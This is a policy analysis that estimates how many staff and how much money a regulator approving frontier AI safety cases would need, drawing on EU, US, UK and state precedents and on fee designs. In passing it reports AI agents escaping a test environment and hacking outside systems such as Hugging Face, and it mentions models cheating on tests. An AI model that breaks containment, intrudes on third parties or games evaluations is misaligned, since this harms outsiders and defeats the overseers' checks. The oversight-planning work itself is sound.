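The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, request access to models, evaluate them, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its global turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The EU regime resembles COMAH more than the offshore regime because developers do not need formal acceptance.

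The EU's AI Office has hired slowly. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, but several months into 2026 it had just over 140. It had meanwhile announced plans for another 53 posts, partly to centralise enforcement, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

Sources put the unit that deals with the most capable models at between 36 and a little over 40 people, probably because they counted the same team at different dates. In late 2024 Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people for safety and compliance alone. Eight think tanks have since asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

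The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

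Most of the work in using a questionnaire is judging whether the answers are credible. AI Founders expects a team of forty to act mainly on complaints. That would be a sensible use of so few people, but it works badly for dangers that only the developer can see.

The first hard case under the EU's AI Act has exposed a shortage of staff and also a gap in the law that more hiring would not fix. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outsiders, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But the Act generally exempts testing done before a model's release, according to Uuk's summary of a New York Times investigation in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), so it is unclear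 whether the Act applies.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month. Doing so would show how much other work the AI Office can handle at the same time. The Elgin gas leak took up 24 of HSE's offshore inspectors, and a unit of forty could not staff two investigations of that size at once. Voss already says enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

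### The American centre

The US body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. The mandate does not include the power to approve or block a model.

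Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026. The 2026 sum was part of the $55 million that NIST received for AI work that year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's actual funding at about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

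Nobody has published a reliable headcount, but the budget limits how large it can be. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people, with almost nothing left for computing.

More money may be coming. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for the centre. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. He proposed that sum in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say how much the centre would need.

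The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns left within a week of his appointment. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), officials pushed him out because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving federal oversight without a permanent head, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

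In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. Critics told the Associated Press that politics could now alter or bury its findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more money. Both could be right, but a body that has to tell powerful companies unwelcome things seems likely to lose more from being unable to publish than it would gain from a bigger budget.

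In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an export control directive that in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, when the Commerce Secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's safety plans. The Commerce Secretary therefore made roughly the decision that an approving AI regulator would make, and the centre that employs the testers did not play a leading role. The process took a few weeks, under a directive that Сизов calls unclear.

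### New York and California

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It is not yet clear what staff the office can attract, and the department's experience is in supervising banks and insurers. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes the Act as similar to California's SB 53, but with more detailed requirements and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours instead of 15 days).

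Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and can face a penalty of up to $1 million each time it violates the framework. The developer must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and normally sends the office a quarterly summary of the risks from using its models internally.

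This closely resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that neither state has to approve a company's rules before they take effect. The states therefore save the cost of expert assessors, but a cautious lawyer has a reason to keep the framework vague, because vague commitments are hard to break.

### Hiring against the laboratories

HSE can narrow the gap between its pay and the oil industry's with a £10,000 supplement. The gap in AI is much larger. Transformer reported that technical workers at the top companies could easily earn seven figures, and that a few earned hundreds of millions of dollars. AISI can pay above the usual civil service rates. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, more than half of which was an allowance on top of an ordinary salary. IFP used the top of the main US federal pay scale in its estimate.

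| Employer | Technical pay | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| European AI Office, autumn 2025 | Recent job advertisements | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025 | £65,000–£145,000 | About $88,000–$196,000 |
| US federal scale, 2025 | Top of the GS-15 grade, Washington | $195,200 |
| Leading AI companies, autumn 2025 | Salary, shares and other benefits for sought-after staff | $1 million or more |

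A $1 million package is eight times the AI Office's top advertised salary and five times the British or American maximum. The comparison exaggerates the gap for some people, because shares can lose value and some of the people a regulator needs, such as experts in safety management or enforcement law, probably couldn't get such an offer. Still, public bodies are unlikely to match these packages for the people who know most about how developers train their models, so they have to attract those people in other ways.

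AISI has recruited better than any other body that examines frontier AI. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government deliberately freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can recruit people of nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. It also piloted "Class Approvals", which Wallich told GovInsider speed up hiring while keeping interviews and oversight. In its first three months it hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to CFG's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*.

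Other civil service rules still cause trouble. Wallich says rigid promotion structures frustrate staff, and name-blind recruitment can make it harder to spot candidates with rare technical skills. Security clearance is slow and often bars experts new to Britain from classified discussions. They are of limited use as assessors if they can't read the classified part of a safety case.

A bigger budget doesn't fix slow hiring. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another AI unit in the same department, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024/25, mainly because of recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025).

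The AI Office has less freedom in hiring than AISI. Its staff must be EU citizens, and managers face pressure to balance nationalities across 27 countries. Hiring takes several months, and some candidates have accepted other jobs while they waited. The office's lead scientific adviser was supposed to lead its evaluation of models. Applications for the post closed in December 2024, but it was still vacant in autumn 2025. The office has since filled it, but had no one in the post for most of the time it was preparing to enforce the law.

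Staff move between AI companies, AISI and the AI Office. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, Simon Möller left Google for the AI Office, and Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office. At least two of the AI Office's staff went the other way in 2025. Jade Leung joined AISI from OpenAI and later became an adviser to the prime minister. Moves between the public bodies spread knowledge but don't increase the number of experts working for governments.

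Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This could work well for testing, because a researcher from a laboratory can be useful in the first week. It suits assessment less well, because people on two-year tours would leave just as they finished training like HSE's, and most would go back to the companies they had been assessing.

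### Outside evaluators at the companies

Developers have begun to give private evaluators much more access than before. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

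Anthropic and OpenAI both keep some control over what their outside evaluators publish. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, each within an agreed scope, but the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

On 5 November, METR published its first assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. METR reached a clear conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but outsiders cannot check the conclusion without that evidence. A public regulator with legal powers could at least read it in confidence.

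METR has traditionally taken no fees from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. This protects it from pressure over fees, but developers can still put pressure on it through access. An evaluator can do little without access, and because the arrangements are voluntary, each developer decides whom to admit.

The companies will choose and pay for the outside auditors in the White House's scheme. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

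The commitments are voluntary, and the White House task force behind them has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards. A company can also replace its auditor, which it cannot do with HSE.

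The EU's Code of Practice, the standard way to comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release, whereas HSE's offshore specialists get about ten weeks for a new production platform.

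None of these evaluators decides whether a developer may proceed, so for now they supply evidence for a safety case. A regulator could hire some of them as technical support contractors, provided it was an intelligent customer. But METR already works inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Under ETSON's conflict-of-interest rule, it could not help a regulator judge any part of a safety case that relied on METR's own findings.

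### Testing a model and assessing an argument

Most of the people counted so far test models. They give a model tasks, such as breaking into a protected computer, and measure how well it does. Assessing a safety case instead means reading the developer's whole argument and deciding whether the evidence supports it.

For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe to release because it cannot plan a serious cyberattack without expert help, its safeguards would make it refuse, and staff would notice and block anyone who got past the safeguards. A tester can check the first two claims directly. An assessor also has to ask whether one trick could defeat all the protections at once, and how many staff watch the alerts on a Sunday night. The assessor then has to decide whether the developer could reasonably do more, which no benchmark measures.

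Much of what testers know is also useful for assessing safety cases. A model's score depends heavily on its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. IFP says evaluators have to experiment to find the setup that brings out a model's full ability, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether a failure was real or came from a badly written question. Models can also cheat on tests, and NIST has published research on this problem. A tester with this experience will know when a developer's reassuring score came from a weak test, just as HSE's explosion specialists knew which computer models left out small pipes.

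Testers have usually had less practice at judging how a company is run, choosing which parts of a long document to examine closely, and justifying decisions that a company's lawyers will attack. Experienced assessors from nuclear or offshore regulation have done all three, but they would need a tester's help to understand the evidence. A new regulator therefore probably needs to hire both and have them work on the same cases.

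The AI Office may be the first public body to need this mixture of skills. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must send it a report on each new frontier model, including their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The report is much like a safety case, except that the company does not need the office to accept it before releasing the model. Most of the office's safety unit have mainly technical backgrounds, in fields such as cybersecurity, and the unit will have to find out by reviewing real reports whether they can also find the flaws in a written argument.

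In November 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. So an organisation of testers can find a fault in a developer's written account, at least when the fault concerns something they know how to measure. A regulator could train recruits on published risk reports by asking each of them to find the weakest claim and say what evidence would settle it, then comparing their answers with those of an experienced safety case assessor.

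## What a regulator approving frontier AI safety cases would need

A regulator responsible for approving the safety cases of five frontier AI developers would probably need about 120 staff and between £29 million and £47 million a year. Both figures depend on guesses, mainly about how often developers would submit safety cases and how much testing the regulator would do itself. With lower or higher guesses, the same calculation gives anywhere from 26 to 800 staff.

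### Estimates based on other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine regimes for auditing risky products and companies, including aircraft certification, medical devices and financial accounts. They concluded that a public body auditing advanced AI would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They argued that public staff should test models directly where the risks are severe and uncertain and the tests involve sensitive information. Private firms could do most of the governance and security audits under the public body's oversight.

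To estimate how many auditing staff AI would need, they divided each regime's auditing staff by its industry's yearly revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the US AI industry. By their count, the Federal Aviation Administration had 1,822 people auditing an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 per billion dollars. At that ratio AI would need 723 people, and they gave a range of 600 to 900.

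The industry has grown since then, so the last column applies the method to an assumed current US revenue of $100 billion, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Regime | Staff per $1 billion | Range at $25 billion | At an assumed $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 66.7 | 1,250–2,000 | 6,670 |
| Aviation | 28.9 | 600–900 | 2,890 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 13.6 | 250–400 | 1,360 |
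| Medical devices | 6.5 | 100–200 | 650 |

The last column is hard to believe, because a regulator does not have four times as many safety cases to read when customers pay the same few companies four times as much for their models. Stein and colleagues call their estimate simplistic and accept that the size of the industry may not match the demand for audits.

The nuclear cybersecurity row deserves almost no weight. It divides 36 staff by $0.36 billion, which should give 100 staff per billion dollars, not 66.7. The $0.36 billion is also an estimate of the market for protecting nuclear plants from hackers, which is much smaller than the plants' revenue. The 36 staff are a third of the staff of a larger programme, which assumes that the programme's duties take equal time. The aviation figure relies on similar equal splits, but it uses the revenue of the industry that the staff audit.

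Stein and colleagues assumed 50 staff for the EU's supervision of large online platforms, one of the nine regimes, because the European Commission was recruiting that many. *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the number at about 138 full-time equivalents in 2025, even though 80 recruits arrived later than planned that year. This suggests that a regulator's first recruitment campaign is a poor guide to its eventual size.

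Banks are a better comparison. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Teams of that size for three to six frontier developers would total 45 to 120 people. This estimate depends on the number of companies, and a large bank, like an AI developer, is complicated and can get into trouble between inspections. But bank supervisors can use agreed measures of risk, and they mostly monitor companies already operating. An AI regulator would also need people to assess new safety cases.

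The European proposals for the AI Office are for 160 to 200 staff, a little above this range. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI's plan for a British licensing body, does not estimate how many staff the body would need.

### Counting the work

Stein and colleagues also asked eleven people with experience of AI auditing how many staff each task would need for one model. For a future where the risks are high, their answers add up to roughly 55 to 460 person-months per model. Most of that total comes from four kinds of testing, which include attempts by outside experts to get dangerous help from the model and tests of whether it deceives people. Each of the four could take 10 to 100 person-months.

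Under a safety case regime, the developer has to collect most of this evidence. The regulator would need 4.5 to 24 person-months to judge it, or about 600 to 3,300 hours. That overlaps with the 133 to 1,110 hours that HSE's offshore assessments took, and it seems reasonable that AI assessments would fall at or above the upper end of the offshore range.

The estimate below uses the workload formula from section 2 and divides each safety case into six topics: dangerous capabilities, alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developer intended), safeguards, security, monitoring and governance.

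| Input | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 3 | 5 | 8 | Assumed |
| Full safety cases per developer each year | 1 | 2 | 4 | Assumed |
| Hours per topic | 100 | 250 | 500 | Chosen to fit the experts' range for judging evidence |
| Updates per developer each year | 4 | 12 | 24 | Assumed |
| Hours per update | 40 | 80 | 180 | Low figure from offshore, others assumed |
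| Inspections per developer each year | 4 | 12 | 24 | Assumed, at 222 hours each as offshore |
| Serious investigations each year, all developers | 1 | 4 | 10 | Assumed, at 1,100 hours each as for the refinery fire |
| Regulator's own testing per full case, in hours | 0 | 1,360 | 5,440 | Ten people for a month on none, one or all four of the largest kinds of test |

The number of full cases depends on when the law requires one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might begin by notifying the government of large training runs, later submit a case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need approval before starting it. If approval were also needed to release the finished model, a developer making one new model a year would submit two full cases a year, as in the central column.

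| Hours of work each year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safety cases | 1,800 | 15,000 | 96,000 |
| Updates | 480 | 4,800 | 34,560 |
| Inspections | 2,664 | 13,320 | 42,624 |
| Investigations | 1,100 | 4,400 | 11,000 |
| Regulator's own testing | 0 | 13,600 | 174,080 |
| **Total** | **6,044** | **51,120** | **358,264** |
| Assessors at 981 hours each | 12 | 53 | 366 |
| With an allowance for trainees | 13 | 58 | 400 |
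| All staff | 26 | 116 | 800 |

The low case has only enough work for seven assessors, but the regulator needs twelve to have two for each topic. The allowance for trainees is about 9 per cent, as in section 4. The last row assumes one other employee for every assessor, close to the ratio in HSE's offshore division in 1992. These employees would include lawyers, administrators, policy staff and a security team to protect developers' secrets.

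The central case has nearly twelve assessors per developer, somewhat fewer than the Federal Reserve had for each large bank. The two methods use different evidence, so their similar results are mildly reassuring. But both assume that AI is about as hard to supervise as the industries their figures come from.

### Which guesses matter most

The next table shows how the number of assessors, before the allowance for trainees, changes when one input is varied at a time and the others stay at their central values. In the central case, the number is 53.

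| Input changed | Assessors at low value | Assessors at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's own testing | 39 | 94 |
| Full cases per developer | 38 | 82 |
| Developers | 34 | 81 |
| Working time spent on casework (70 or 40 per cent) | 45 | 79 |
| Number and length of updates | 49 | 70 |
| Hours per topic | 43 | 68 |
| Inspections | 44 | 66 |
| Investigations | 49 | 59 |

No single change takes the total above 94. The high case reaches 366 because its inputs multiply each other, and it would be surprising if all of them were high at once. A government planning a regulator could reasonably start from the central case and keep enough money in reserve to double the number of assessors.

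The regulator can partly choose how much testing it does. If it did none and relied on reports from the developer and outside evaluators, its assessors would have no direct way to find out whether a reassuring result came from a weak test. Repeating every large test would mean running a second laboratory. A sensible compromise seems to be repeating one important test for each safety case, chosen only after reading the case so that the developer doesn't know in advance which result the regulator will check.

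The share of time available for casework is less worrying than it was for offshore assessors, because AI assessors don't have to fly to platforms. But they probably have to spend more time keeping up with research, so 60 per cent could still be too high an estimate.

The scope of the law could change the workload as much as any factor in the table. ControlAI proposes requiring licences for training, for large data centres and for applications built on licensed models. If 500 companies a year sought an application licence and each review took 15 hours, the regulator would need about eight more assessors. Under the proposal, the regulator would automatically approve applications that did not significantly increase the model's capabilities. This would save much of the time, but somebody would have to check that companies were describing their products honestly.

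*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators would need more resources if AI development spread to more companies or became harder to predict. In the central case, each extra developer adds enough work for nine or ten assessors.

### What it would cost

ONR spends about £161,000 per full-time-equivalent employee, including offices, IT and technical support. At that rate, the 116 staff in the central case would cost £18.7 million a year.

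ONR's salaries would probably not attract enough people who know how developers build frontier models. The more expensive version below assumes that the regulator pays every assessor £300,000, or about £430,000 with pension and national insurance contributions. That salary is more than twice AISI's top advertised salary in 2025, but well below the $1 million packages at the leading companies.

Computing costs are the weakest part of the estimate. The table uses £1 million a year in the low case, £1 million per full safety case in the central case and £2 million per full safety case in the high case. As a rough check, AISI's budget is about £19 million more than 250 people would cost at ONR's average, and that difference has to cover AISI's higher pay, research grants and computing. So £10 million for computing in the central case is at least plausible.

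| £ million a year | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and overheads at ONR's cost | 4.2 | 18.7 | 128.8 |
| Computing | 1.0 | 10.0 | 64.0 |
| **Total at ONR's pay** | **5.2** | **28.7** | **192.8** |
| Extra pay for assessors | 4.1 | 18.2 | 125.6 |
| **Total at competitive pay** | **9.3** | **46.9** | **318.4** |
| Average per developer, ONR's pay | 1.7 | 5.7 | 24.1 |
| Average per developer, competitive pay | 3.1 | 9.4 | 39.8 |

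Matching a $1 million package for every assessor would raise the central total to about £65 million. But some assessors would come from nuclear or offshore regulation and could not get such an offer from an AI company. If only half of the 58 assessors needed the £300,000 salary, the central total would fall from £46.9 million to about £37.8 million. The regulator would then have to justify paying some assessors three times as much as others for similar work. ONR already has a milder version of this problem with its pay scales.

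The European Commission spent €21.2 million on staff for platform supervision in 2025 and €21.4 million on everything else, including IT, outside experts and technical support. ONR spends about three-quarters of its budget on staff. In the central case at ONR's pay, staff costs are a little under half the total, close to the Commission's split. A digital regulator that divided its budget as ONR does would probably have too little for equipment and outside help.

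### Models that change every few weeks

An offshore platform changes little in the year after HSE accepts its safety case. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the developer adjusts the model or the software around it and users find new uses for it. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

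That is good advice, but it could be expensive. If each of five developers changed its system every week and the regulator spent 80 hours on every change, updates would take 20,800 hours a year instead of 4,800. The regulator would need more than 16 extra assessors and would still delay developers every week.

The safety case could instead set limits within which the developer may make changes without asking the regulator. For example, it might allow any change that keeps the model's scores on specified dangerous tasks below an agreed level and does not weaken the safeguards. The developer would report these changes, and inspectors would check a sample. Any change outside the limits would need a new assessment, as a material change does offshore. Writing good limits would take time in the first safety case, and a developer might still find a dangerous change that stays within them.

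Fast decisions also require more people. Suppose three developers submit full cases in the same month, which is likely enough when they are racing to release similar models, and each case needs 250 hours from alignment specialists. The regulator would need four alignment specialists to finish in ten weeks, the time HSE's offshore specialists get, and ten to finish in four weeks. The central case has only about nine assessors per topic, and they would also have inspections to do. A government that promises developers a decision within a month has to pay for specialists who will sometimes be underused.

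### Assessing without settled standards

HSE's specialists can compare a pressure valve with decades of engineering standards. For AI, Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are nascent. They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches current best practice. At the second, auditors have more access and rely less on what the company tells them. The third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

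Even with a larger budget, an AI regulator could not be certain that a developer was telling the truth. For now, its assessors would have to decide how much doubt is acceptable, and they would disagree. The first few cases would therefore take longer than later ones. The regulator could begin with exemplar cases, as HSE did offshore, and choose models already on the market so that a slow decision would not delay a release.

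Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look at the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes decisions about safety. This is a strong argument for keeping plenty of inspection in the estimate, because a company might have an excellent safety case for a released model while using a more dangerous one internally.

Keeping assessors independent of developers would also be difficult. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from industry. An AI regulator that needed to hire 58 assessors probably could not refuse everyone who had recently worked for a developer, so it would need rules on former employers like those in section 4.

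AISI is the obvious place to find staff, and ControlAI proposes turning it into the regulator. That would be much quicker than starting from nothing, but the government would lose much of its research capacity unless it replaced the people who moved to assessment. Developers might also be less open with AISI once it could block their products, so the regulator would need a legal right to the information that AISI now gets by asking.

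A country could save some work by relying on another country's assessments. ONR already works with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators on reactor design assessments, partly to reduce duplication and speed up reviews in a second country. If an AI regulator could rely on a partner for half of the work on full cases, it would save 7,500 hours in the central case, or the work of about eight assessors. This would first require another country to have a regulator that does such assessments, and the AI regulator would still need people who could judge the quality of its partner's work.

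### AI tools for assessors

AI could reduce the number of assessors a regulator needs, and ONR has begun testing it in nuclear regulation. Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR ran a funded programme of AI pilots in a secure test environment to help its leaders decide how to use AI in regulation. It also gave all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In a separate project, ONR used AI to help simplify its technical guides for inspection and assessment, which became 36 per cent shorter on average.

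The shorter guides are useful, but the 36 per cent refers to words, not hours of assessment. An inspector who already knows the guide may save very little time. To estimate the saving, a regulator would need to give similar safety cases to assessors with and without the tools, then compare the hours they took and the faults they found.

If AI tools saved 30 per cent of the time spent on full safety cases and updates, the regulator would need about six fewer assessors in the central case. The savings might be larger for testing, because AI can run experiments and read long records of a model's behaviour. They would probably be smaller for inspections and investigations, since much of that work is asking people questions.

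Developers can use the same tools to write longer safety cases. A company can now produce a thousand pages in an afternoon, and reading them would use up some of the time that assessors save. A page limit for the main argument would help, with the supporting evidence in a form that the regulator's software could search.

The regulator would also have to check its tools. It could run them on old safety cases with known faults, and on copies to which its staff had added new faults, to see how many the tools missed. A tool that raises hundreds of false alarms could take up more time than it saves. Someone would have to repeat these checks whenever the tool's supplier changes the underlying model.

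A regulator that uses AI models to help assess AI safety cases would face a problem that a nuclear regulator does not, because the companies that make the best models are the ones it assesses. A model made by Anthropic might have the same blind spots as the model described in Anthropic's safety case, and sending the safety case to a model run by OpenAI would reveal Anthropic's secrets to a competitor. The regulator would need to run models from several developers on its own secure computers, which would add to its computing costs. It should also keep enough specialists to assess an important case without AI tools.

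### Charging five companies

The central case at competitive pay costs £46.9 million a year. Spreading that over 51,120 hours of casework gives an hourly rate of £917, compared with £332 for HSE's offshore work. The developers could probably afford it, but there are so few of them that the regulator's funding would be at serious risk if one stopped paying.

The table shows four ways of dividing the regulator's costs between five developers, and a fifth option in which taxpayers pay for everything. It assumes that the largest developer has 40 per cent of the industry's revenue and causes 30 per cent of the regulator's work, and that the smallest has 5 per cent of the revenue and causes 10 per cent of the work.

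| Method | Largest developer pays | Smallest developer pays | Income lost if the largest stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £9.4 million | £9.4 million | 20% |
| Hourly charges | £14.1 million | £4.7 million | 30% |
| Levy on revenue | £18.8 million | £2.3 million | 40% |
| One-fifth from taxes, the rest split between levy and hourly charges | £13.1 million | £2.8 million | 28% |
| Taxes only | Nothing | Nothing | None |

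Equal shares would be simple but hard on small developers. For a company with revenue of $500 million, a £9.4 million share is about 2.5 per cent of that revenue. A levy on revenue avoids this, but makes the regulator depend heavily on the largest company for funding.

A levy on computing power would charge developers according to how much they used for training. This makes some sense because the largest training runs are the most likely to produce new capabilities. But a company that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power would pay less, even though its safety case might take longer to assess because the method was new. Developers also regard their use of computing power as confidential, so competitors could not check that everyone was paying a fair share.

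**The EU's platform fee** shows how a levy can exempt companies that still need supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission charges the largest platforms and search engines for the cost of supervising them. The fee depends on how many users a service has in the EU and cannot exceed 0.05 per cent of the provider's worldwide net income, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. A company that makes a loss therefore pays nothing. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported that Snapchat's owner had confirmed it would pay nothing. Meta and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, objected that loss-making competitors escaped the fee even if they created a lot of work for the regulator, according to Techzine's *X and Amazon pay approximately no supervisory fee for European DSA*.

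This cap would be a serious mistake for AI. With a limit of 0.05 per cent of profit, the regulator could charge a developer £9.4 million only if the developer made at least £18.8 billion a year. A fast-growing company that spent all its income on computing power could need more of the regulator's time than any other and pay nothing, because it would have no profit. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem, though the regulator would still need to charge a minimum fee to very young companies with no revenue.

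By March 2026 the European Commission was also facing eleven court cases about the EU fee. According to Digital Watch's *CJEU annuls DSA fees for Meta and TikTok*, the EU's General Court annulled the two companies' 2023 fee decisions because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. Both cases are now under appeal. Some companies also object to how the Commission calculates profits for a whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). An AI levy would raise the same problem, since Google has many sources of income besides AI and some of its competitors do not.

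Even so, every company paid its share of the €54.8 million the Commission charged in 2025 by the deadline, including those that were suing. Requiring developers to pay fees before challenging them would protect an AI regulator's cash flow, although the regulator might have to return the money years later if it lost.

The Commission collected €15.7 million more than it needed for 2025, because it hired people later than expected and spent less on other things. The surplus was more than a quarter of the forecast, and the Commission will take it into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. A new AI regulator would probably underspend in its first years for the same reasons, so the law establishing it should specify what happens to the surplus. Letting the regulator keep some of the money as a reserve would be better than returning all of it.

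**New York's RAISE Act** is the existing law closest to a fee on frontier developers. It will apply to companies that had revenue of at least $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These companies must pay "pro rata" shares of the oversight office's direct and indirect costs. The law's text, published in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or the number of companies. The office can make rules to settle this, but given the EU's experience, it would be safer to put the formula in the law.

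The Act is stronger on non-payment, because it bars a large developer that has not paid its share from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The office can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, and can claim an amount equal to any unpaid share. For a company with revenue of $500 million, these penalties matter much less than losing access to the state.

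An approving regulator would have similar leverage over developers with new models to assess, because it could refuse to start an assessment until the developer paid. It would have less leverage over a developer with no new model planned, and would need to recover the debt through the courts.

A developer could also leave the country. Under a revenue levy, if the largest developer left, the other four would have to pay two-thirds more to keep the budget unchanged. The regulator could eventually shrink, since an average developer accounts for about ten assessors' work, but rehiring experienced assessors if the developer returned would be harder than losing them.

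A developer that pays 40 per cent of the regulator's budget could threaten to leave the market. A company would seldom leave a large market over an £18.8 million fee, but it might leave over a rejected safety case, and the regulator's managers would know that they would then lose the fee.

Tax funding removes this threat and suits the period before the first safety cases arrive. The EU chose it for the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large technology companies. Storyboard18's *EU rules out supervisory fee for big tech under Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that the Commission decided against a supervisory fee, despite calls for one like the platform fee. But relying on taxes alone would leave an AI regulator as exposed to ministers as a nuclear regulator is.

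The mixture in the table seems the best of these arrangements, even though the regulator would lose more than a quarter of its income if the largest developer left. Taxes would pay for part of the permanent team, a levy on AI revenue for more of it, and each developer would pay by the hour for its own cases. The government should also guarantee to replace a departing developer's fees for two years. The guarantee would cost at most £26.2 million in the central case, and it would let the regulator reject the largest developer's safety case without having to dismiss its own staff.
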